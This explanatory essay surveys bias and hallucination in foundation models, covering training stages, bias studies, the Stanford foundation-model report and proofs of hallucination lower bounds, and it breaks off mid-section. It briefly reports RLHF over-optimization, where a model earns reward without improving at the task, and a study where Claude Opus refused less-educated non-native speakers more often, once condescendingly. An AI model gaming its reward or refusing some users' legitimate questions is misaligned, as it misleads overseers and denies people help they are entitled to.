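# Bias and hallucination in foundation models: how the risks change with scale, and whether fine-tuning can remove them

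## Foundation models, hallucination, bias and the methods used against them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base on which others build particular applications. The best-studied foundation models are language models, which take in and produce text, but the term also covers models of images, speech and proteins.

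Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. They also sometimes portray or treat groups of people differently, which is known as social bias. Developers try to correct both faults by training the model further or by giving it documents to work from.

### How developers train a language model

A language model computes its output from parameters, which are adjustable numbers; the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In pretraining, software runs the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

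−log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is zero if the model gave the true next token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Truth and fairness do not appear in this formula. A model picks up the capital of France because many texts mention it, and it picks up common misconceptions and stereotypes by the same route.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, produced "George W. Bush", followed by text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. The fact was right, but the output resembled a fragment of a web page.

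In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model with the same next-token objective on a much smaller set of chosen examples, here questions paired with good answers. One example might pair "Who was the US president in 2006?" with a one-sentence reply. After training on enough of these pairs, the model answers the question and stops.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model on judgements of whole answers. It begins with ratings: the model generates several answers to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. For the 2006 question a rater might see "George W. Bush" beside "Dick Cheney", or a crisp reply beside a rambling one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B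 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. In the last step, the policy update, the language model (the "policy") generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes over-optimization, in which a model gets better at earning the score without getting better at the task. The ratings have a weakness of their own, since a rater who does not check facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure".

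Tülu 3 405B, which is the same size as the Llama base model but has been through all these later stages, answers Lambert's prompt with "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and a second sentence giving the dates of his two terms. The later training changed the form of the answer but not the fact. RLHF is now only one part of this "post-training". Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example against a stored solution to a mathematics problem. Post-training can take much less computation than pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, Lambert puts it at 147,000 hours of processor time against 2.8 million, though the share has been growing.

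Retrieval changes the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When a system uses retrieval, it turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents and places them in the model's input beside the question. For the 2006 question, it might fetch a list of presidents, which adds little. Retrieval helps much more with the question of who is president now, because the answer may have changed after the developers collected the training data. It also introduces a new source of error, because the model can misreport a retrieved document.

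### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that the supplied source does not support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", without mentioning a supplied source. The difference matters because contradicting the facts and contradicting a source are separate errors, which researchers check for in different ways.

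In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucinations that contradict facts about the world. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, one at Harvard in 2005 and the other at MIT in 2007. All three got both the title and the year wrong. Each answer is plausible for a computer science thesis, so a reader could detect the error only by looking the thesis up.

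*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates contradiction of a source with an article stating that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch this error without knowing anything about vaccines. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. If the article misprinted the year and the summary silently corrected it, the summary would be unfaithful, at least under the definition in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), which counts any inconsistency with the source.

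Many papers call a contradiction of the input "intrinsic" and other hallucinations "extrinsic", but they disagree on what "extrinsic" covers. (The Stanford report's "intrinsic bias" is unrelated and refers to bias already present in a model before anyone adapts it.) In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data, so an answer that was correct at training time but is now out of date, such as the name of the previous president, does not count. Kalai and colleagues include contradictions of external reality, so their wider definition counts that answer, which is false for the person asking. Two benchmarks can therefore report different hallucination rates for identical outputs, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

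### Social bias

Social bias means systematic differences in how a model's outputs portray or treat groups of people. Establishing it requires a pattern over many answers. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) adds the condition that the differences must arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. The broader definition, without this condition, is more useful for current models because some of the differences researchers now find favour historically disadvantaged groups.

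*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates how a model portrays groups, how it affects who gets jobs, loans and other opportunities, and how well it performs for each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost the same division.

Stereotyped portrayal is the most familiar kind of bias. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reproduces an example from the same year in which a model continued the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a ..." with "Texas cartoon contest and opened fire."

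Foundation models can treat people unequally in decisions and advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the prompts did not mention family circumstances.

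The direction of a model's bias can differ from task to task. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had fourteen models decide whether to call back candidates with identical résumés but different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, favoured women in callbacks and men in salary advice, so a single number is a poor description of a model's gender bias.

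Unequal accuracy means that some groups get worse answers to the same questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models they tested were less accurate when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus declined to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. In one refusal, the model said the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered correctly for other users. The biographies were mostly machine-written caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect, and newer models have replaced all three. False answers are hallucinations,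 and giving them more often to one group is also a social bias.

### Two senses of scale

"Scale" can mean a model's size, counted in parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training data and computation usually grow with parameter count, so it is hard to say which of the three caused a change in behaviour. Recent comparisons are even harder to interpret because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

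"Scale" can also mean reach, the number of applications and people that depend on the same model. A relatively small model can have a wide reach. BERT, a Google language model far smaller than GPT-3, was already one of the signals Google Search used when Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the search engine had 4 billion users. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its models reach more than a billion active users and two million businesses, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

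A fault can become rarer per answer while touching more people. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example | Earlier chatbot | Later chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a false statement | 10% | 1% |
| Users | 1 million | 500 million |
| Questions per user per day | 10 | 10 |
| False answers per day | 1 million | 50 million |
| Users who get at least one that day | about 650,000 | about 48 million |

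The last row multiplies the number of users by 1 − (1 − e)^10, where e is the error rate, and assumes that errors are independent. The later chatbot is ten times as reliable but misleads over seventy times as many people a day. Whether the world is worse off depends on what the new users would have consulted instead. When everyone uses the same model, real errors are not independent, because many people who ask the same question may get the same wrong answer. The Stanford report discusses this as homogenization.

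### Reducing, hiding and removing a fault

When a developer retrains a model and its score on a bias or hallucination test improves, the score alone does not show what changed in the model. The fault may be gone, it may be less frequent, or it may now occur only in cases the test does not cover.

Reduction is the easiest to show. A researcher runs the same test before and after the change, with enough questions to rule out chance, and checks what else changed. The last check matters because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of questions answered correctly. An average gap between groups can also mislead, because unfair decisions in opposite directions cancel out. Gao and colleagues therefore also count the résumé pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo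 decided differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443.

To show that a fault is hidden, a researcher has to detect it by another method after the usual test no longer does. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) did this for word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its list leaned towards "he" or "she", and had then set that lean to zero for words such as "nurse". After this correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict which way the other 4,000 had leaned. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before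 the correction and 50% for guessing.

Large language models can behave similarly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared what models associate with African Americans when the group is named and what they associate with text in African American English. GPT-4 associated adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" with the named group, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" with the dialect. Bias can also appear when the setting changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with hiring tests on which models showed almost no bias when instructed to avoid it. When they kept the instruction but added realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates,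 gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates.

A fault has been removed only if it is gone and does not return under new prompts, in new settings or after further training. The last condition is needed because of results like those in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), which used artificial tasks with known rules and found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training on a related task restored an apparently lost capability. How far this applies to the largest models is open to dispute. Lambert rejects the view that post-training only adjusts style, and points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

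No finite set of tests can prove that a fault has been removed, because one more test could make it reappear. The strongest possible evidence is that every serious attempt to bring it back has failed. Karvonen and Marks located the directions in a model's internal activity that track race and gender, and neutralized them while the model was running. The race and gender gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually below 1%. This reduction holds up well in unfamiliar settings, but it falls short of removal because a small gap remains and the original behaviour returns if someone switches the edit off.

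## What the Stanford report on foundation models said

In March 2021, students, faculty and researchers at Stanford University formed an informal group to discuss models such as BERT and GPT-3. Their discussions led to a report by more than 100 people, posted in August 2021 and revised in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bommasani and colleagues describe a large part of the report as a survey of existing work. Its 26 sections cover capabilities, applications, technology and society, and a different subset of the authors wrote each one. They note that not all of them hold every view in the report, and the sections sometimes differ, for example on retrieval.

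The report is also less useful today because its section on adaptation covers fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval, but not RLHF, which later became a standard part of training chatbots.

### Many applications, one model

The central argument rests on two trends, which Bommasani and colleagues call emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a model's behaviour arises from training without anyone designing it. Homogenization means that more and more applications use the same components. In the 1990s, different applications began to share learning algorithms. From about 2010, deep learning let them share network designs as well. With foundation models, they share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of BERT, RoBERTa, BART, T5 or a few others.

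The last step matters most for bias and falsehood. Two companies that share only an algorithm train on their own data and make their own mistakes, but if they share a trained model, they start with the same mistakes. Because nobody designed the model's behaviour, nobody has a full list of the faults to look for. The authors conclude that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business".

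Bommasani and colleagues write in the abstract that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects, but in the introduction they write only that AI systems "might inherit the same problematic biases". They also say that an application's developer can restrict the outputs, add a classifier that catches toxic text, or check answers against documents. With such precautions, they write, even a model that can produce toxic text "might be tolerable". "Inherit" can therefore mean that a fault remains in the adapted model or that it reaches the application's users, and a fault can remain without reaching them.

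The section on AI safety extends the argument to correlated failures. If a hospital uses one application to draft prescriptions and another to check them, and both rest on the same model, the checker may miss the very errors that the drafter makes. Bommasani and colleagues write that such failures could occur "in principle"; measurements of shared errors came later. The section on education adds that feedback can make bias persist or grow after release. A tutoring system that wrongly gives one group of pupils easier exercises will then collect data showing those pupils doing easy work, and training on that data could reinforce the mistake.

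Homogenization can also help, because an improvement to a shared model can benefit everything built on it. The report compares a foundation model to an operating system. Attackers target an operating system because so many programs depend on it, but for the same reason its makers can afford to spend far more on security than the makers of any single application could. The report also cites a 2019 finding by Shafahi and colleagues that a model trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) can keep its resistance after adaptation to other tasks. That finding concerns security, and a repair for bias or falsehood might not carry over as well. Applications also wouldn't all benefit at once, because a company that has already fine-tuned its own copy of the old model would have to adapt the repaired one before its users noticed any difference.

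### Intrinsic bias and extrinsic harm

Bommasani and colleagues define intrinsic biases as "properties in foundation models that portend harm", and extrinsic harms as those that arise in specific applications. If a base model associates nursing with women, that association is an intrinsic bias. If a hospital adapts the model to screen applicants for nursing jobs and it wrongly rejects men, those men suffer an extrinsic harm. If another company uses the same model to sort invoices, the association might never affect anyone.

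The distinction is needed because a foundation model's developer cannot foresee every use, so a test of the base model may reveal a bias without showing whom it will hurt. Testing the finished application may reveal the harm, but not its source. The report lists several possible sources, including the training data, a lack of diversity among developers and the wider social setting. It calls identifying the responsible one "source tracing", and describes this as important for assigning legal responsibility but technically difficult. It was difficult partly because the common software libraries of the time did not record in detail which model a developer had adapted from which, so there was often no record to help determine whether an application's error came from pretraining or adaptation.

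In the section on evaluation, Bommasani and colleagues propose measuring some properties of foundation models directly, for example by adapting psychologists' tests for social bias in people. They add that these measurements should have predictive validity, meaning that a measurement of the base model should predict what happens in applications. Without that link, a developer could lower the base model's bias score and leave the applicants in the hospital example no better off. They treat the link as something for researchers to establish.

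Much of the report's discussion of bias concerns unequal performance. The world has more than 6,000 languages, and the multilingual models of the time were each trained on about 100. Fula, a West African language, has over 65 million speakers but few if any resources for building language technology. In the training data, English text was far more abundant and often cleaner than text in other languages, and models did better on languages that resemble the best-represented ones. In medicine, Bommasani and colleagues point to a long history of bias in datasets and clinical trials, and call for representative data for both training and evaluation. If a group is missing from the evaluation data as well, testing will not show that the model serves it badly.

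### Bias and model size

Bommasani and colleagues make their most direct claim about size and bias in the report's section on robustness, which covers how models perform on data unlike their training data. They count demographic biases among spurious correlations, which are patterns that help a model predict its training data but fail elsewhere. Citing 2020 work by Sagawa and colleagues, they write that the problem "cannot simply be addressed with larger models". For example, if most photographs of cows in a training set show them on grass, a model can learn to recognize cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Medical-image models have similarly relied on surgical markings.

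They say this happens because the correlations are in the data for both pretraining and adaptation. In the cow example, using the grass to identify the cow lowers the training penalty whether the model has a million parameters or a hundred billion. More parameters give the model more ways to represent a cow, but they don't stop it from lowering the penalty by using the grass.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, foundation models may "exacerbate or mitigate" the effects of spurious correlations, depending on the task and the training data. Broad data can help when a correlation holds in only part of it. They cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who found that pretrained language models could avoid some spurious correlations by learning quickly from counterexamples. But when a stereotype is common across much of the web, broad data contains it too, and they cite studies that found demographic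 biases in GPT-3 and other language models.

The report's evidence from image recognition also suggests that the breadth of the data matters more than the size of the model. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on varied images and text from the internet, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, both reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher. Using a larger model alone had done little to close the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Because this evidence concerns sketches rather than social groups, it supports the general mechanism more than the claim about demographic bias.

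One result in the report shows that scale can help people whom earlier systems served badly. GShard, a large translation model, improved most over single-language models for the languages with the least data, and its gains grew with model size. But these gains were measured against weaker models for the same languages, so they do not show how far the gap with English closed.

Bommasani and colleagues also discuss scaling laws, which are mathematical relationships between a model's performance and its size, data or computation. Where such a law holds, researchers can use small models to predict how a large one will perform. They could in principle do the same for bias by measuring it at several sizes, fitting a curve and checking the prediction on a larger model. The main obstacle is emergence, in which new behaviour appears as models grow. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its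 prompt, while the much smaller GPT-2 had shown only slight signs of this ability. An unfamiliar form of bias could appear with size in the same way.

### False statements

Bommasani and colleagues write much less about false statements than about bias, and their account of them is less developed. Inequity and fairness have a section of about six pages, but none of the 26 sections is devoted to falsehood. The section on misuse covers disinformation, which differs from hallucination in that it involves a person who intends to cause harm. The passages relevant to hallucination are scattered through the sections on law, medicine and technology, under terms such as "fake facts" and "factual accuracy".

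The report's clearest explanation of falsehood is in its section on AI safety. A language model may learn to predict the next word of every document in its training data "regardless of veracity", whereas users may want only "true or helpful text". This mismatch explains why a model repeats a popular myth, but it does not fully explain why three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since those titles need not have appeared in the training data.

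The report gives its most concrete warning in the section on law. It says that a model drafting a legal brief must not create "fake facts", a problem that it says had already "come up in current models". Courts can sanction lawyers who file documents containing false statements.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on a point of contract law. US courts generally enforce a clause that fixes damages in advance, unless the sum is so high that it amounts to a punishment. GPT-3 stated this rule correctly. The researchers then described a contract for a Toyota Corolla under which the seller owed one million dollars if the car arrived late. GPT-3 answered that the buyer was entitled to the million and had suffered a loss of that size, although the question mentioned no such loss. In a third prompt, the researchers called the sum exorbitant and stated the legal rule. GPT-3 still answered that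 the buyer was owed the money, and that the sum was not exorbitant because the parties had agreed to it.

The report presents this as a failure of legal reasoning, but it also fits the definition of hallucination, because the model invented the million-dollar loss and its last answer contradicted the prompt. A few answers from one model cannot establish how common such errors were, but they show that a model can state a rule correctly and still produce a falsehood when applying it. Supplying a model with correct information may therefore not be enough.

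Bommasani and colleagues write that a medical model's predictions must agree with established medical knowledge, and that the model must quantify its uncertainty or "choose to defer to an expert when uncertain". Deferring is a form of abstention, and it works only if the model is least confident where it is most likely to be wrong. A model that is confidently wrong about a drug dose will not defer. They also write in the same section that a system answering patients' questions "must guarantee factual accuracy", which is a much higher standard because a system could defer sensibly in nearly every difficult case and still not meet it.

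None of these passages predicts whether larger models will make fewer false statements. The report's doubts about the benefits of size concern spurious correlations and may not apply equally to factual accuracy. For example, a larger model might learn more dates and names while keeping the same stereotypes.

### What the authors thought could be fixed

Bommasani and colleagues were cautiously positive about fine-tuning. They wrote that further training on carefully chosen data, possibly repeated over several rounds, had "shown some success in mitigating harmful behavior", as had methods for steering what a model generates. They were referring to bias against particular groups and toxic language, and did not make the same claim about false statements. They also expected that fair and safe models would need work on data collection and pretraining as well as adaptation, and advice from experts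 in the relevant fields.

The report's introduction says that studying a released model can reveal its defects, but may not be enough to design better architectures or training objectives that would fix them. It suggests that developers might need to build models that "look quite different from what exists today". If so, even very good fine-tuning would be correcting faults that the process of building models keeps producing.

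For individual errors, the Stanford report discusses model editing, which changes a model's answer to one input, such as a phrase it mistranslates, while leaving unrelated answers alone. Methods at the time varied in how reliably they did this without damaging the rest of the model, and repeated edits caused the model to forget other things. Editing is much better suited to correcting one known false statement than to correcting a fault that appears in thousands of statements nobody has found yet.

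Bommasani and colleagues discuss retrieval mainly as a way to keep models up to date, since a developer can replace a paragraph in a database without retraining the model. They call the approach promising but name two difficulties. The system has to find the right passage, and the model then has to base its answer accurately on that passage. A model can still get the answer wrong when it has the right passage, as GPT-3's last answer about the Toyota illustrates.

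The section on computer systems presents retrieval as a successful design that keeps the model small and its knowledge easy to update. The section on model architecture agrees that retrieval makes the origin of information easier to trace, but warns that a model which relies on it too heavily may learn less general ways of representing knowledge. The introduction mentions the use of retrieval that comes closest to preventing hallucination, which is checking a generated answer against relevant documents. This differs from supplying the documents beforehand, because the check can reject an answer that the model has already got wrong.

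Bommasani and colleagues distinguish proactive interventions against unfairness from reactive recourse. One proactive method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. For a sentence about a male doctor, it might add the same sentence about a female doctor, so that the data no longer links the job to one sex. Recourse includes ways for an application's users to send complaints to the developers responsible. Bommasani and colleagues "do not view unfairness as inevitable". This is compatible with their doubts about fine-tuning, because they also count institutions, laws and decisions about deployment, such as whether to release a model, among the possible remedies.

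### Criticism of the name and the approach

Several researchers, including Su Lin Blodgett, Ernest Davis, Jitendra Malik and Gary Marcus, wrote extended commentaries on the report. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who had led the writing, responded to the wider debate in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

Much of the debate was about the new name, which could cut these models off from existing criticism of large language models, including research on their biases. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged a risk that this history of criticism "may be lessened or even erased". They replied that the word "foundation" makes the older criticisms more serious, since a fault matters more when other things rest on it. They added that a foundation can be bad, and that existing models were "shaky foundations in significant ways". They also denied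 that such models are the foundation of AI as a whole.

The reply deals well with the complaint that the name flatters the models, but less well with the worry about lost history, because a newcomer who searches for "foundation models" may never find the earlier papers, whatever the authors intended. The report does better here, since it cites earlier research on bias in language models from its first page.

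In a passage that Stanford HAI quotes, Malik lists perception, action in a physical world and language "grounded in this world" among the important components of AI. Grounding means connecting words to the things they describe. It matters for hallucination because a model trained only on text has no experience of the world to compare the text with. Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models can and increasingly should be grounded. Their examples were CLIP and MERLOT, the second of which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech.

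Foundation models include more than text models, but grounding a model in images does not guarantee that its output is true. The report's section on security describes an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it, which CLIP classified as an iPod because the written word outweighed the apple's appearance.

### Claims that evidence can test

Words such as "may" and "might" protect many of the report's statements from refutation. Five of its main claims become testable if one adds a result that would count against them:

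1. Larger models do not lose their demographic biases through size alone. To refute this, researchers would need models of different sizes trained on the same data, with a gap between groups that disappears as size grows and stays away on new tests. A gap that only shrinks would not be enough.
2. Applications inherit bias from the model they are built on. Researchers can take several base models, adapt each in the same way, and check whether the more biased ones produce the more biased applications. If they do not, the strong version of the claim in the abstract is wrong.
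3. Fine-tuning on chosen examples reduces bias but does not remove it. A fine-tuned model that stayed fair under new prompts, in new settings and after further training would be strong evidence against this.
4. Applications that share a model tend to fail on the same people or questions. The fair comparison is with equally accurate applications built on different models, because any two systems will share some errors on hard cases.
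5. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model truthful, and giving it a correct document does not guarantee a faithful answer. The first half would fail if false statements disappeared as base models became better at prediction. For the second, researchers can supply the right document every time and count how often the answer still contradicts it.

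## Mathematical arguments about what training can and cannot remove

The Stanford report's account of false statements explains repeated myths better than invented facts such as the dissertation titles. Since 2023, computer scientists have explained invented facts mathematically by proving that, under certain conditions, a base model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones. For some kinds of fact, they can also calculate a minimum rate of false statements.

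### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that no rule can predict, such as a woman having a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard would be right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes a sentence of this kind from scratch, it is almost certainly false, because there are a great many equally plausible false sentences for every true one. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts like those of arithmetic, where it can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

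The hallucination rate for unpredictable facts depends on how many of them the training data missed. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 statements, 200 of which appear only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being absent from the other 999. The next statement to arrive must have about the same chance of being new.

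The argument also needs the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements: those that the model generates with a given probability should, on average, occur about that often in real text. In the example, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Their simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability for n training documents, is

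hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny for something like lunches and a large training set.

This result assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, the documents contain no errors, the world does not change, and no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Errors and change make the model's task harder, so allowing for them would probably raise the rate. The assumption about likelihood matters more, because it fails when a person eats the same lunch every day, and a model could learn that habit. As a hypothetical example, Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about lunch are one-offs, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

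### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Two years later, the same two researchers and two colleagues extended the argument to prompts, "I don't know" answers and other kinds of error. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares writing a valid text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

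They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It marks a text as valid if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 states that

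generation error ≥ 2 × test error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the probability that those texts have in the training data.

The factor of 2 arises for each of the two possible mistakes on the test. A false text that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The model can also reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 15% of the test, and so 30% of the training data. A calibrated model must also give 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% goes to errors.

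The proof does not depend on the model's design or on its producing one word at a time. The condition that can fail is calibration. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the texts above the threshold had too much probability in total, scaling down their probabilities would lower the training penalty. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this, as the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about free text, because choosing among four letters is a much narrower task than writing.

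### Birthdays in numbers

Suppose a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and its training text always answers birthday questions with a date. Nothing in its training favors any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all on the test, including the right one. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, for a test error of 50%. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a floor of 99.7% on the generation error. The actual error is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

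For a whole population, the floor depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question. If N is the number of examples, then with 99% probability

error ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error in this case would be at most about 20.1%, so the floor is close to the best a calibrated model can do. They often summarize the result as "at least 20%", but this is a good approximation only for large N, since the same formula gives less than 8% with a million examples.

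Their method memorizes every birthday in the training data, including those that appear only once, and answers all of those correctly. Its errors concern people who never appeared, and the birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how many such people there are. A real model may also fail to recall a birthday it saw once, which would add to the errors.

The formula also shows that a model can avoid errors by answering correctly about everyone it has seen and replying "I don't know" about the other 20%. It then gives 20% of its probability to replies that the training text never contains, so δ is 0.2 and the floor falls to zero. Adding many "I don't know" replies to the training text would not produce this behaviour through imitation alone. The model would learn how often people decline to answer, but it needs to decline when it lacks the answer itself.

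### What a larger model can fix

Because the theorem links writing errors to judging errors, the well-studied causes of misjudgement also apply to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues discuss several of these causes in the 2025 preprint. They do not sort the causes by whether a larger model would help, but the answer usually follows from the cause itself.

| Cause of error | Example | Would a larger model help? |
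|---|---|---|
| The model is too simple for the pattern | Choosing "his" or "her" from a word early in the sentence | Yes |
| The model stores repeated facts unreliably | Titles of published papers | Probably |
| The text reaches the model in an awkward form | Counting letters when the input consists of tokens | Not by itself |
| The training data lack the fact | A private person's birthday | No |
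| The training data contain the error | A conspiracy theory | No |
| The problem is too hard to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | No |
| The prompt is unlike the training data | Whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead | Unclear |

The simplest case is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common, it must get at least half of the endings wrong. A model that uses the whole prompt can get every ending right.

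Models have been notorious for inventing references, which is harder to explain with the singleton argument. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data, and by that argument models should make few errors with them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters must also store much besides titles. If they are right, larger models should invent fewer references, and so should models that look titles up in a database.

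Making a model larger is sometimes the wrong way to fix an error, as letter counting shows. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Adding parameters does not help a model with facts missing from its training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, which might contain those facts, but the gain may be smaller than expected. Kalai and Vempala note that many collections have a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, and that the share of items that appear only once often stays roughly constant as these collections grow. For example, a larger web crawl includes more pages about town meetings, and those pages name more people whom no other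 page mentions.

These lower bounds apply to false statements about the world. Kalai and Vempala see no comparable argument that a model must contradict a document it is given, because its answer can be checked against the document and discarded if the two conflict. Unfaithful summaries therefore have to be studied by experiment.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The lower bounds apply to base models. Post-training can break calibration and teach a model to abstain, and many methods have reduced hallucination this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore make a second argument, that hallucination persists because of how developers measure progress.

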